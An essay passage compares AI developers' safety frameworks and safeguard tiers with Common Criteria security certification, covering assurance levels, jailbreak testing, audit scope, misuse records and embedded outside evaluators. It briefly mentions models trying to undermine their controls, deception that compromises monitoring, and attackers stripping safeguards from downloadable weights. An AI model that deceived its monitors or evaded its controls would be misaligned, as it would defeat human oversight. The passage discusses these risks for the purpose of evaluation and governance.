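Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold had to move from the ASL-2 safeguards to the stricter ASL-3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy, which also provided for a list of worrying capabilities with no fixed threshold or safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy several times in 2026 and now also publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for help with developing new biological and chemical weapons, so danger still determines where the threshold is set. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical if it could open new ones.

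Anyone who later compares misuse between tiers will have to allow for this. A vendor chooses EAL4 for its firewall, but a model reaches a higher tier because it can do more damage. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse each of two models:

| Invented example | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeed | Chance that a success causes harm | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
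| Older model, lower tier | 50% | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Newer model, higher tier | 95% | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| Newer model with the lower tier's safeguards | 50% | 500 | 1 in 50 | 10 |

The higher tier's safeguards prevent nine out of ten cases of harm, but the tier still seems to do twice as badly as the lower one. The useful comparison is between the last two rows, which concern the same model. A developer can estimate the difference between them by running the same recorded attempts through both sets of safeguards. AI developers could therefore have much better evidence than Common Criteria ever produced, because nobody can remove a firewall's evaluation to see what difference it made. The estimate would still be too favourable if real attackers adapted to the stronger safeguards.

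### Levels that grade the checking

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose are the closest equivalent to EALs. Each level describes how much an auditor examines and what the auditor could still miss. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
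| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| AAL-3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Also the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

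A January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible at the time.

The last column improves on Common Criteria, whose certificates don't state as plainly what an evaluation at each level can miss. But buyers could misread an AAL the same way as an EAL. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion would tell buyers only how closely it had been examined. The levels are also as untested as EALs were in the 1990s. More access plausibly reveals more problems, but nobody has yet shown how many more.

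### Naming the attacker

Customers can't tell from a label such as "High" which attackers the safeguards can stop. An AI developer could describe the attacker its safeguards should withstand, as AVA_VAN grades do, by stating that attacker's skill, time and money.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests models against widely accessible jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that it should refuse. Its minimal standard requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of these jailbreaks, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Multiple frontier models don't meet it. The standard resembles AVA_VAN.1, where the evaluator starts from publicly known attacks. Because such attacks take little skill, failing the test is serious and passing it is only weak evidence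 that a model would resist experts.

Anthropic has tried to prepare for stronger attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set a goal in February 2026 of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Its longer-term goal is to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

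Comparing the system with real people is more convincing than estimating points from a table, but Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result itself. The result also concerns how well the company searches for jailbreaks. To judge how well its safeguards resist them, customers would need to know how many hours of work each successful jailbreak took.

A safeguard tier should state both how much effort it takes to find a first successful jailbreak and how quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak after it becomes public. Like the Tarn 40's malformed packet, a jailbreak that takes an expert six weeks to find can be easy for anyone to use once someone publishes it.

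### Scope and dates

Customers could at least see from Fortinet's Security Target that the evaluation did not cover SSL VPN. An AI developer should likewise publish which versions and uses of a model its testers covered. The testers might have examined the chat application but not agents that use other software, versions that customers have adapted, or accounts whose data the developer doesn't keep. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of one part.

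A claim about safeguards should also state its date and the conditions under which it applies. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, whereas Brundage and colleagues say an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A claim might read, "Tested on 3 March with version 6 of the model and version 12 of the classifier."

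If every update cancelled the claim, though, developers would again have to choose between patching and keeping the claim, and might delay an urgent fix. They could avoid this by rerunning automated tests after each change and withdrawing the claim only if the results got worse. Outside auditors could concentrate on things that change more slowly, such as how a developer decides to release a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division of work.

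Even a prompt outside review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, but the review covers models as they stood on 15 July. Because the review gives the July date, readers can see that it may not apply to newer models.

### Recording outcomes from the start

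AI developers and their evaluators can avoid the gap in NIAP's records, because they are still writing their first agreements and can include a duty to publish totals. The most useful records would be:

- serious attempts at misuse, and the share that the safeguards blocked
- jailbreaks that testers found before release, with the hours each took
- the time between the discovery of a jailbreak and its fix
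- confirmed cases of harm, with the tier and safeguards in force at the time

Cases of harm alone would be too rare to show whether a tier works. Suppose three developers each release four models at the same tier and no catastrophe follows. Even if each release had a 22% chance of leading to a catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in twelve releases (0.78^12). So a clean record of this size can't rule out an unacceptable risk. Blocked attempts and successful jailbreaks are much more common, and developers can count thousands of them.

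Harm can also be hard to trace. Someone planning an attack may use several models and an ordinary search engine, and investigators may never learn which of them helped. An absence of known cases is therefore only partly reassuring, as it is with forged signatures from a broken security chip.

There are too few AI developers for the kind of regression that might work for firewalls, because researchers couldn't separate the effect of a tier from everything else that one company does differently. Testing several safeguards on one model avoids this problem.

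### What changes when the developer runs the model

Most customers use the leading models over the internet, on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can therefore change the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas the Tarn 40's vendor can only publish a patch and rely on the ministry to install it. For hosted models, a fast response can make up for some flaws that testers miss, so a tier based only on testing before release leaves out much of the protection.

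The developer can also watch for misuse, which a firewall vendor usually can't do, but some customers don't want the developer to keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse in the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some attackers used credentials stolen from business customers, which Anthropic says is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

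Anthropic's solution is to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls and still look for misuse. It planned to introduce this in phases from late 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, which presumably makes some misuse harder to investigate. Anyone making a claim about safeguards should say whether it applies to those customers.

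Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can try to remove the safeguards on their own computers. This makes a downloadable model harder to fix than a firewall, because most firewall owners at least want the patch. A misuse tier for such a model should therefore grade what it can still do after a capable attacker has worked on removing its safeguards. The developer has to make that judgement before release, while it can still change or withhold the model.

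### Embedded evaluators and paid laboratories

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ for each arrangement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own in unusual detail.

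| | Common Criteria laboratory | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | From the vendor | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | The product and its design evidence, with source code from EAL4 | Employee-like, for six people | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | A short Certification Report | METR's own report; Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce's own report; OpenAI can request redactions and excludes results on internal-only models |

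METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. This removes the financial incentive that most worries critics of Common Criteria laboratories. But evaluators still depend on a company's goodwill for access, and one that publishes harsh findings might lose it. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

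Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body outside management that is meant to put the public benefit first, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Brundage and colleagues would go further. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit, and a separate body with government-approved standards could revoke an auditor's accreditation. As with Common Criteria laboratories, that power would matter only if the body were willing to use it.

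*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. METR has already disagreed with the company in public. METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Disagreements between a Common Criteria laboratory and a vendor, by contrast, stay in private documents.

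The evidence behind an assessment is harder to publish than its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know how much evidence is missing, which readers of a Certification Report usually don't.

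OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and Transluce says it isn't getting this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Under one of the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

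*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a jailbreak that others could copy. But if assessors published only the state of the safeguards after the fix, outsiders would again not know how many problems the evaluation had found.

Paid laboratories share a method, which gives them one advantage over embedded evaluators. METR and Transluce examine different things at different companies, so readers can't tell from their reports which company has the better safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

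So far, the embedded evaluators have also mostly worked on other risks. METR's November reports on Anthropic are about the automation of AI research. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Doing this work inside a company makes sense. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most severe risks, which can arise before release.

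Misuse by customers is a different problem because it happens mostly after release. An evaluator would need to examine the classifiers, the monitoring and the records of past attempts, then try to get past the safeguards with a stated amount of time and money. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, so it may already be doing some of this. OpenAI could add this evaluation to its next round of assessments, with evaluators at both companies following the same test method.
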